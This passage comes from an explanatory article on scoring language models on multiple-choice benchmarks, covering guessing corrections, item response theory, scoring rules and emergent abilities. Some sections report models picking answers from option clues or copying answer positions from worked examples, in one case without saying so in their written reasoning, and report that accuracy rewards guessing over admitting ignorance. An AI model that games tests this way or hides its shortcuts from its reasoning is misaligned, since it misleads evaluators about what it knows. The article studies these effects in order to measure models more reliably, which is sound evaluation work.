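| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 40% |

Accuracy is a single number, so it can't determine both *k* and *g*. The classical correction solves for *k* only by assuming that *g* is 1/*n*.

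### A guessing floor for each question

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, treats each question separately. It estimates an ability for every test-taker and a difficulty for every question from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. In its three-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

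Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing floor *c* is the chance that a test-taker of very low ability gets the question right. With a floor of 0.25, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success, halfway between the floor and 100%.

The equation has the same form as the one with *g*, except that the chance of knowing the answer now depends on ability and difficulty. The floor can also differ from 1/*n*. A four-option question with two absurd distractors might have a floor near 0.5, and one with a tempting distractor might have a floor below 0.25. But estimating three numbers for every question requires answers from many test-takers, and most studies of language models test a few dozen models at most.

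Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, had 12 commercial models and 3,773 four-option questions in biology and chemistry. They therefore set the discrimination to 1 and the floor to 0.25 for every question, which leaves difficulty as the only property that varies. They calculate it from *p*, the share of models that answered the question correctly:

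$$b = \log\frac{1-p}{p-0.25}$$

The floor changes how much each answer counts towards a model's ability estimate. If a model has only a 30% chance of getting a question right, a correct answer is probably luck. The equation for estimating ability gives the difference between a right and a wrong answer to that question less than a quarter of the weight it has on a question the model has a 90% chance of getting right. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates.

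OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest score on the chemistry questions, 44.0%, which is 19 points above the floor. GPT-5.5 had the highest, 79.5%. The classical correction turns these scores into 25% and 73%. By that measure, GPT-5.5 answered nearly three times as many questions from knowledge as GPT-3.5-Turbo did, although its raw score was less than twice as high.

The fixed floor causes problems on questions that few models get right. If three or fewer of the 12 models answer correctly, *p* is at most 0.25 and the difficulty formula has no solution. Jin and colleagues replace *p* with 0.251 in these cases, which gives a difficulty of 6.6, while a question that four models answer correctly has a difficulty of only 2.1. One model's answer can therefore make a question look far harder, when the cause might be a misleading distractor or a wrong answer key. Jin and colleagues also count empty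 and unreadable replies as wrong. If a company's filter blocks questions about dangerous chemistry, its model can score below 25% on material it knows.

### Answering without the question

Besides guessing at random, a model can get an answer right without knowing it by using clues in the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, removed the questions from three benchmarks and showed four open-weight models only the lettered options. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter, by up to 33 percentage points. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Meta's LLaMA-2 scored 58.5%, perhaps because the machine-written wrong options differ in style from the correct ones.

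The researchers tested three explanations, one of which was that the models had memorised the tests. To check this, they kept the question but removed any useful difference between the options, for example by printing the correct answer four times. A model could then do well only if it had memorised the letter of the correct answer, and the models beat the baseline only once, and by a small margin. This is good evidence against memorised letters, but the test would not detect a model that had memorised the wording of the answer, which could also help it choose from the options alone.

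They then gave the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On the school science questions of ARC and on MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they were given all four options together. Comparing the options must therefore have helped. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, a model might pick the even one because it stands out.

The last explanation was that a model can work out the missing question. The researchers asked LLaMA-2 to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC questions where the model chose the correct option and wrote a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of these cases, its question meant the same as the original. Working out the question takes some knowledge of science, so when a model answers without seeing the question, we shouldn't assume that its whole score comes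 without knowledge.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* tested how much a model could gain from the options if it learned to look for clues in them. It trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. The last column shows the results after the correction for guessing.

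| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2, questions that invite common false beliefs | 50% | 83% | 66% |

On MMLU-Pro, the formula would estimate that the model knew a third of the answers, even though it never saw a question. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. That reduced the chance of a lucky guess, but the new distractors seem to have made the correct answers easier to recognise. In the original TruthfulQA, a model could often find the correct answer by picking the odd one out, so TruthfulQA v2 has only one distractor per question. The trained model still scored 83% on the new version.

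These results show that the options contain clues, but not that an ordinary model uses them when it can read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, well below the 41% reached with it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compares the same models with and without the question. On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question, so clues in the options can't explain the whole score. On SuperGPQA, however, some models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-5 Mini, scored about the same either way. Clues might account for most of their accuracy there, though similar totals don't prove that a model got the same questions right both times. Letting models reason first raised accuracy without the question in 15 of 36 comparisons, so it did not remove the problem.

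### Taking the options away

An evaluator can prevent these shortcuts by not showing the options. In answer matching, the model reads the question and writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the key. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compared this method with others on difficult competition mathematics, where a program could check the written answers. It measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Answer matching reached 0.97 even with a second model of only 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26, and in 85% of its disagreements with the program, the model got the question right with options but wrong without them.

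In one of the other methods, the evaluator presented each option separately and gave credit only if the model accepted the correct one and rejected all the others. This gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43. The two methods therefore gave credit for quite different sets of questions, which their accuracy scores alone would not show.

When models had to write their own answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, their accuracy fell by over 20% and several changed rank. The best model scored 60%.

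Part of this drop has causes other than luck or shortcuts. A person may recognise the name of a chemical in a list without being able to recall it, and a model that does the same has at least partial knowledge. The options can also help a model notice its own mistakes. The researchers observed that models often solved a multiple-choice question as if it had no options, then tried again or checked each option if their answer was not on the list. These extra steps made the multiple-choice replies longer, which is why answer matching cost no more than multiple choice despite using a second model.

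Many questions also don't work without their options. Two human graders kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single answer, which removed more than half and left a larger share from science and mathematics. The study did not test whether a model could fool the second model, for example by giving several answers at once. A benchmark of written answers is therefore a better test of what a model can produce, but it covers a narrower range of questions.

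### Copying the worked examples

The solved questions in a prompt can also give away the answer. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) studies this with a test called NonsenseQA. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of five to twenty random words, followed by four options of one to six random words each. The correct option is picked at random, so knowledge can't help and a model should score about 25%.

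Thirteen open-weight models answered the questions, with five worked examples each. They could reason in writing and were scored on their generated answers, not on probabilities. When the correct options were placed at random, all the models scored about 25%.

The researchers then moved the correct option to the same place in all the examples and the test question. If the answer to every example was C, for instance, so was the answer to the test question. They repeated this for each of the four places. Some models had median scores above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS referred to the example answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B did not mention them but still consistently scored above 50%, so reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal that it has copied a pattern. The correction for guessing would turn a score of 95% into an estimate that the model knew 93% of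 the answers.

The experiment shows that reading the answer from generated text, instead of from probabilities, doesn't protect a score from patterns in the examples. But the experiment is artificial. A normal test doesn't have the correct option in the same place every time, and following the pattern of the examples is sensible when a question is meaningless. The experiment doesn't measure how often a model would follow the pattern against its own knowledge.

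Nowak and colleagues reduced the effect by replacing the letters with dashes and asking for the full wording of the chosen option. With these changes, eight of the 13 models averaged 25% even when the correct option was always in the same place. GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 still scored well above that. A simpler precaution is to order the options in the examples independently of those in the test question.

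### Rewarding guesses over admissions of ignorance

Evaluators want to subtract guesses from accuracy scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that guesses also affect which models developers build. They compare models that hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods, to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a four-option test. One writes "I don't know" for the other 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses and scores about 70%. A developer who chooses by accuracy will pick the second model, even though about 30 of its answers are false.

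This holds however unlikely the guess is to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, gives the example of a person's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and "I don't know" has none. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives a short proof. If at least one possible answer is correct, the answers' probabilities of being correct must add up to at least one, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

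The 2026 paper also tests two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions without options. The researchers asked the questions first as written, then again with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
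| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |

In the first test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its lower score in the first test came from declining to answer rather than from having less knowledge. Guessing led it to answer an additional 62% or so of the questions and raised its accuracy by about 6 points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

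This is strong evidence that accuracy can favour a model that guesses, but weaker evidence that accuracy scores are why models hallucinate. Establishing the second claim would require showing that developers' choices depended on those scores. To support that claim, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Evaluators could instead penalise errors or give credit for abstaining.

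The argument applies to answers that a model writes. In letter scoring, the evaluator takes the most probable letter even if the model would have declined to answer, so every model guesses on every question.

### What accuracy does well

Accuracy remains the usual measure partly because it requires only the chosen answer, so the commercial models in FUSE, the open-weight models in NonsenseQA and a class of students could all take the same test.

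It also counts the result of any written reasoning. In the mathematics comparison, cloze scoring had a π of only 0.07, so the option with the highest probability barely indicated whether the model could solve the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* suggests that this is because cloze scoring doesn't let the model write out its reasoning.

Random guessing also distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts absolute scores, since every model that answers all the questions has the same chance of a lucky guess. *Check The Scoreboard* ranked 31 models with a penalty for wrong answers and the option to abstain, and the order stayed close to the ranking by accuracy. Shortcuts can distort rankings more than guessing does, because some models may use them more than others.

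People who use a model usually see only the text it writes, not its probabilities. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.45 but writes a wrong one, the user gets a wrong answer. Accuracy on generated answers counts that error, but it is still an imperfect measure of ordinary use because few users supply four options with their question.

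## What do the option probabilities show that the chosen answer does not?

In the Python example, two models chose B and received the same mark, although one gave B a probability of 0.97 and the other 0.30. Researchers measure such differences in several ways, which vary in whether they use the answer key and in how they treat the distractors.

### Five measures

The key probability is the option probability of the correct answer. The margin between the top two options is here a difference in probability, not in logits. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the options:

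$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

*q<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of option *k*, and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability. With four options, it reaches its maximum of 1.39 when they are equally probable. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 1.2 for Model 1 and 4.0 for Model 2.

The last two measures are losses, so lower is better. If *g* is the key, they are:

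$$\text{log loss} = -\log q_g \qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_k \left(\mathbb{1}[k=g] - q_k\right)^2$$

The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for every other option.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key probability | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Margin | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
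| Entropy | 0.17 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| Log loss | 0.03 | 1.19 | 1.39 |
| Brier score | 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

On every measure, Model 2 is close to a model that has no preference at all.

Log loss depends only on the key probability, and it has no upper limit. A key probability of 0.01 costs 4.6 and one of 0.001 costs 6.9, so a few confident errors can dominate an average. The Brier score never exceeds 2, but it also depends on how the model divides the rest of its probability. If the key has 0.4 and the three distractors have 0.2 each, the Brier score is 0.48. If a single distractor has the whole 0.6, it is 0.72. The log loss is 0.92 either way. (Some researchers use a simpler Brier score that squares only the key's error. It gives Model 2 a score of 0.49 instead of 0.65, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.)

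An evaluator can calculate margin and entropy without an answer key, but neither measure can distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one.

### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster has ruled out A and C, and the evidence makes B correct with a probability of 0.7 and D with a probability of 0.3. The forecaster could report those numbers, or could report something more or less confident. These are the average results over many such questions:

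| Reported probability of B | Key probability | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | infinite | 0.60 |

Log loss and the Brier score are both lowest at 0.7, the probability that the evidence supports. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities always gives the best average score and nothing else does as well. For the Brier score this takes a line of algebra. If option *k* is correct with probability *r<sub>k</sub>*, the average score is:

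$$\sum_k (q_k - r_k)^2 + \sum_k r_k(1 - r_k)$$

The second sum doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if every *q<sub>k</sub>* equals *r<sub>k</sub>*. The average log loss, −Σ *r<sub>k</sub>* log *q<sub>k</sub>*, is also lowest in that case.

Key probability is not a proper score. It keeps improving as the forecaster exaggerates, so a developer who picked models by mean key probability would favour overconfident ones. Accuracy is the same in all four rows, so a forecaster judged by it has no reason to report 0.7 rather than 1.0. To get a low log loss or Brier score, a model must favour the right options and also be calibrated, meaning about as confident as its record justifies.

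### Four patterns

The measures are easier to interpret alongside all the option probabilities. The first and last rows below are Models 1 and 2, and the other two are invented.

| | A | B (key) | C | D | Mark | Margin | Entropy | Log loss | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 5.03 | 1.93 |
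| Split between two | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Nearly flat | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.38 | 1.19 | 0.65 |

Three of these four patterns get the same accuracy score. The margin can't distinguish the split pattern from the flat one, and entropy can't distinguish the two confident patterns from each other. An evaluator needs at least two numbers, such as key probability and entropy, to tell all four apart.

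The split pattern looks like partial knowledge, which the correction for guessing does not account for. In the Python example, the model would be unsure only about the space. Whether its answer is marked correct is close to a coin toss, since a tiny change in the prompt could make D the most probable option.

A confident wrong answer can indicate a misconception or a faulty answer key. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) looked for faulty questions by replacing the distractors with city names, which should make the correct option obvious. They then read the 30 questions that models still got wrong. In 21 of them, the city names had caused the problem. For example, a question about where to eat blowfish now had Tokyo as an option. The other nine had possible faults in the original question or key. One MMLU question asks for a biotic (living) factor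 that affects population growth, but its key is the destruction of the ozone layer. In another, a spreadsheet had changed the correct answer from 1/6 to "6-Jan". Among 373 questions that experts had checked separately, the method flagged only two of the nine that the experts had found faulty.

A sharp peak also doesn't show that the model would rate the other options as wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gave models lists with two or more correct options and found that the most probable correct option led the least probable one by 55 to 74 percentage points on average. In 36% to 60% of the lists, at least one correct option got less than an even share. Even so, the models ranked every correct option above every distractor in 52% to 85% of lists. So a probability of 0.02 shows that the model ranks another option higher, but it doesn't show that the model would rate this one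 as false.

### Less noise from the same questions

Option probabilities also make a test more precise. If a model gives the key a probability *p* and an evaluator samples one answer, the mark is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The variance of that mark is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.21 for Model 2. The evaluator could avoid this noise by reading *p* directly.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how much of the uncertainty in a test score comes from this source. He treats the *N* questions as a random draw from a larger pool, which gives the average mark a variance of:

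$$\frac{\text{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}$$

When a model's answers are sampled, the variance of its accuracy score has two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, some of which are harder than others, and the other comes from sampling the answers. Scoring each question by *p*, the probability the model gives the correct option, removes the second part. If *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the parts are 1/12 and 1/6 per question, so using *p* removes two thirds of the variance. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error falls from 1.6 percentage points to 0.9. An evaluator who sampled one answer per question would need 3,000 questions to get the same standard error.

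Sampling several answers per question achieves part of this reduction. In the same example, two answers cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

How much reading *p* reduces the variance depends on how confident the model is. If the model gives the keyed answer a probability of 0.97 on half the questions and 0.03 on the other half, sampling contributes only 12% of the variance, so reading *p* helps little. Miller also limits the method to models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

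The gain from reading probabilities is larger when an evaluator compares two models question by question rather than only by their averages. Suppose each model's probabilities for the correct answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, so they tend to do poorly on the same questions. If the evaluator reads probabilities, comparing scores on each question halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12 per question. (Miller gives 1/9, but his own formula gives 1/12.) If the evaluator samples one answer from each model instead, the variance only falls from 1/2 to 5/12.

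Greedy choice also removes the randomness of sampling, but Miller advises against it because it rounds the probability of the correct answer to 0 or 1 on every question. In the true/false case where these probabilities are evenly spread, rounding raises the variance from 1/12 to 1/4, the same as with sampled answers. The added variance now comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs can't remove it.

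Rounding can also change the average. Suppose the key probabilities on a true/false test are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Their mean is 67%, but accuracy by top choice is 75%, because the key is the more probable option on 75% of the questions. Mean key probability estimates how often a sampled answer would be right, assuming the model always writes one of the options, while accuracy by top choice is how often the most probable option is right. A model that behaved like Model 2 on every question would have an accuracy of 100% and a mean key probability of 30%. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calculates the two measures separately.

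### Smooth probabilities and sudden jumps

The difference between those two quantities became important in an argument about emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness usually came from how researchers scored the answers.

Suppose the probability of the correct option is 0.22, 0.27, 0.32 and 0.37 in four models of increasing size, while the most probable wrong option stays at 0.30. The probability of the correct option rises by the same amount each time, but the mark goes 0, 0, 1, 1. Accuracy on the whole test jumps if the correct option overtakes the wrong ones at about the same model size on many questions, and rises gradually if this happens at different sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formalizes this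 with a continuous score *Z<sub>s</sub>* at scale *s* and a threshold τ. A test measures only the probability that *Z<sub>s</sub>* exceeds τ, which can change sharply while *Z<sub>s</sub>* changes smoothly.

Requiring an exact written answer has a similar effect. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability 0.5, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole sum right 3% of the time. At 0.7 per digit the figure is 17%, and at 0.9 it is 59%.

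Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two measures, which were whether the top option was correct and whether the text matched exactly. When they rescored multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump, using the Brier score, which is calculated from the option probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

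Switching to a continuous measure is not always enough to forecast test results, although that result suggested it would be. An overlapping team reported this in a follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed the amount of computation used in training. On the harder part of ARC, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured against everything the model might write. After the team rescaled the probabilities to sum to one over the options, that share fell to about 40%. It was about as low for the Brier score and lower for accuracy.

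The key's option probability depends on the distractors' raw probabilities as well as its own. Suppose a small model gives the key a raw probability of 0.04 and each of three distractors 0.02. The key's option probability is 0.40. If a larger model gives the key 0.06 and each distractor 0.05, the key's raw probability rises by half, but its option probability falls to 0.29. Larger models often assign higher probabilities to all the plausible answers, and for a given probability on the key, the total on the distractors varied by several orders of magnitude. Predicting a model's accuracy therefore requires predicting the probability of each distractor as well as that of the key.

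Other work challenges the idea that jumps come only from the scoring method. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' results on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test, during training. Accuracy, key probability and the Brier score all began to improve markedly once the model's pretraining loss (its average log loss on ordinary text) fell below a certain level. The Brier score also improved before that point, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models were learning the answers. If the keys are evenly distributed, a model that always puts 0.7 on A and 0.1 on each of the other three options has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it merely stops favoring A and spreads its probability evenly, its score improves to 0.75.

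*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models from many random starting points to add numbers. The models' results fell into separate clusters of success and failure, even under a continuous measure based on the loss of the worst-predicted token. By contrast, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of two leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The scoring rule can create a jump, but some jumps remain after the rule is changed, so we have to check each case.

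A continuous measure may be useful to developers however this dispute ends. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy with bits per byte, the base-2 log loss of the correct answer's text divided by its length in bytes. The paper defined signal as the spread of scores between different models and noise as the variation between the last few saved versions of one model. Switching from accuracy to bits per byte raised the ratio of signal to noise from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 6.6 to 44.8 on the harder part of ARC.

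They also tested whether the scores of small models trained on 25 different collections of text ranked those collections in the same order as the scores of models about seven times larger. On the harder part of ARC, the order matched for 83% of pairs of collections when the models were scored by accuracy and 95% when they were scored by bits per byte. Bits per byte improved the match on 90% of all the benchmarks. But both sizes were scored with the same measure, so these figures show that a small model's bits per byte is good at predicting a larger model's bits per byte. Predicting the larger model's accuracy would still require accounting for the wrong options, which bits per byte ignores.

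### What the wrong answers add

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the distractors as evidence. Item response theory normally uses only whether each answer is right. The paper's LLM Nominal Response Model (LLM-NRM) extends it to the probabilities of all the options.

The starting point is a statistical model that Bock published in 1972 for human test-takers. It gives the test-taker an ability θ<sub>j</sub>, and gives every option of every question two numbers of its own:

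$$p_{jik} = \frac{e^{a_{ik}\theta_j + c_{ik}}}{\sum_{k'} e^{a_{ik'}\theta_j + c_{ik'}}}$$

This is the probability that test-taker *j* chooses option *k* on question *i*. The intercept *c* is the option's general attractiveness, and the slope *a* is how much that attractiveness rises or falls with ability. The slopes sum to zero on each question, and so do the intercepts, because adding the same constant to every option would not change the probabilities.

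To try this on the Python question, we can use invented slopes of −0.8, 1.0, −0.6 and 0.4 for options A to D, and invented intercepts of 0.3, 0, −0.5 and 0.2.

| Ability | A (Error) | B (key) | C | D (with a space) | D's share of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 86% |

Weak test-takers mostly choose A, while strong ones who make a mistake nearly always choose D. So someone who answers D is probably more able than someone who answers A, although both score zero.

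Language models depart from Bock's assumptions in three ways, and Fei and colleagues add something for each. Some models give sharper probabilities than others whatever they know, so each model gets a sharpness *s<sub>j</sub>*, which works as an inverse temperature. Some prefer certain letters, so each model gets a position bias δ<sub>jk</sub> for every position. With these two additions, the score of an option is:

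$$u_{jik} = s_j\,(a_{ik}\theta_j + c_{ik} + \delta_{jk})$$

The third addition is for questions that are too hard, where a model may fall back on a habit such as answering C. A gate between 0 and 1 sets how far this happens:

$$G_{ji} = \sigma\left[w_0 - \kappa(\theta_j - \tilde{b}_i)\right], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The gate opens as the question's difficulty *b̃<sub>i</sub>* rises above the model's ability. The numbers *w*<sub>0</sub> and κ, which are the same for all models and questions, set where this happens and how abruptly. Difficulty here means the ability at which the key is as probable as all the distractors together. Solving for it exactly would be slow, so they use a straight-line approximation around an ability of zero:

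$$\tilde{b}_i = \frac{\log\sum_{k\neq g} e^{c_{ik}} - c_{ig}}{a_{ig} - \sum_{k\neq g} w_{ik}a_{ik}}, \qquad w_{ik} = \frac{e^{c_{ik}}}{\sum_{k'\neq g}e^{c_{ik'}}}$$

For the invented Python question this gives 0.89, and the exact answer is 1.02. The complete model then mixes the option scores with the fallback habit ρ<sub>jk</sub>:

$$p_{jik} = \frac{e^{(1-G_{ji})u_{jik} + G_{ji}\rho_{jk}}}{\sum_{k'} e^{(1-G_{ji})u_{jik'} + G_{ji}\rho_{jk'}}}$$

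The biases δ and the habits ρ each sum to zero for every model. If the gate is shut, the sharpness is 1 and there is no position bias, the formula reduces to Bock's. A program finds all the numbers at once by minimising:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i,j,k} p^{\text{obs}}_{jik}\log p_{jik} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The first part is log loss, with the language model's observed option probabilities in place of a single correct answer. The second part keeps the abilities from moving far from zero.

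Fei and colleagues fitted LLM-NRM to 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, using letter scoring without written reasoning. To test the fit, they hid a fifth of the model-question pairs at a time and predicted which option the language model would favour. LLM-NRM was right 70.7% of the time. The best method based only on right and wrong answers reached 64.3%, even when supplemented with each distractor's overall popularity.

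How much does the identity of a wrong answer add? They measure this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely an answer pins down the test-taker's ability. Under Bock's model, the information from one question is:

$$I_i(\theta) = \sum_k p_{ik}a_{ik}^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_{ik}a_{ik}\Big)^2$$

For the invented Python question at an ability of zero, this is 0.55, compared with 0.31 if we knew only whether the answer was right. Across the real questions, knowing which wrong option was chosen added 101% on average. The formula guarantees that the addition is never negative, so only its size is a finding. If the statistical model is correct, an evaluator could get the same precision from about half as many questions.

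They also estimated the abilities of language models that had not been used to fit the questions, using only the answers those models got wrong. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from all the information, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of that agreement arises because the full ranking uses the same wrong answers. Right and wrong marks alone gave 0.979, so they are still the better guide if an evaluator can have only one of the two.

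A comparison with scores from the website Arena is more persuasive because the votes behind them had no part in the fitting. On Arena, people enter their own prompts and vote between two models' replies. For the 48 models that appeared in both datasets, the LLM-NRM abilities had a rank correlation of 0.920 with the Arena scores, compared with 0.866 for raw accuracy. The gap is a little over twice the larger of the two standard errors. The votes measure which replies people prefer, though, which is not the same as what the models know.

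Bock's plain model did worse than accuracy on this comparison. Its correlation was 0.831 when it used only each language model's top choice, but fell to 0.766 when it used all the probabilities, presumably because it treated differences in sharpness and letter preference as differences in ability. Raw option probabilities reflect much besides knowledge, and an evaluator who doesn't separate out these other influences may do better to use accuracy.

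### When models disagree about the leftovers

Song and Park give another reason for caution. They looked only at the options that a model did not choose, rescaled those to sum to one, and measured how evenly the probability was spread:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{k \neq \hat{c}} q'_k \log q'_k}{\log(n-1)}$$

Here *ĉ* is the chosen option, *q′<sub>k</sub>* is the rescaled probability of option *k*, and *n* is the number of options. A value of 1 means the remaining options are equally probable, and a value near 0 means one of them has nearly all of the probability they share. The split pattern above scores 0.30, and the nearly flat one scores almost exactly 1.

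Different models hardly agreed about which questions score high on this number, though they should if it described the question. Song and Park compared three models of seven to nine billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The average rank correlation between models ranged from 0.028 on MMLU to 0.177 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. When they added three larger models, the averages ranged from −0.010 to 0.087.

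One likely reason is that a confident model leaves very little probability for the other options. Model 1 scores 0.89 on this measure, but that score reflects how it divides only 3% of its probability, where small quirks of the model can matter more than the content of the options. Average scores also differ between models, with Gemma-2 9B at 0.754 and Qwen-2.5 7B at 0.320 on the same CommonsenseQA questions.

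This is consistent with the results from LLM-NRM. Song and Park measured how evenly the leftover probability was spread across the wrong options, and two models can match on that while preferring different distractors, or prefer the same distractor to different degrees. Fei and colleagues pooled 189 models, tracked which distractor attracted models of each ability, and adjusted for each model's sharpness and habits. Together, the two studies suggest that wrong answers are informative in aggregate, but that we shouldn't read much into how one model divides its leftover probability on one question. Song and Park reached a similar view of their own measure and used it only to describe whole benchmarks.

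### Which questions do people find hard?

Another way to test the measures is to see whether they predict something outside the model. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had 13 open-weight models answer questions from two American licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. For each question they recorded four things about a model's response, then compared them with how difficult the question had been for real candidates. These are the rank correlations for the best model on each measure, ignoring the sign:

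| | USMLE | PANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Key probability | 0.327 | 0.386 |
| Margin | 0.327 | 0.384 |
| Entropy | 0.287 | 0.384 |
| Right or wrong | 0.270 | 0.269 |

All three probability measures predicted question difficulty better than the plain mark. This is partly because a mark from one model has only two values and can't put hundreds of questions in order. Within a single model, the difference could be large. For Llama 3.1 70B on the PANCE, key probability (the probability assigned to the correct answer) reached 0.386 and the mark only 0.135. Margin and entropy, which measure how uncertain the model is without using the answer key, did about as well there as key probability.

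The advantage of key probability over the mark disappeared for some reasoning models. On the USMLE, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a correlation of 0.021 for key probability and 0.124 for the mark. Xiong and colleagues read the probabilities after letting such models write up to 512 tokens. By then the reasoning has usually reached an answer, so the final letter's probability may reflect little of any earlier uncertainty.

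Asking models directly about difficulty also worked better than using their probabilities. When a model judged which of two questions was harder, the best correlations were 0.424 and 0.439. Adding the four response measures to those judgments raised the correlation on new questions from 0.425 to 0.447 for the USMLE and from 0.450 to 0.480 for the PANCE, but these gains were small enough to be due to chance.

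## When does a high probability reflect knowledge?

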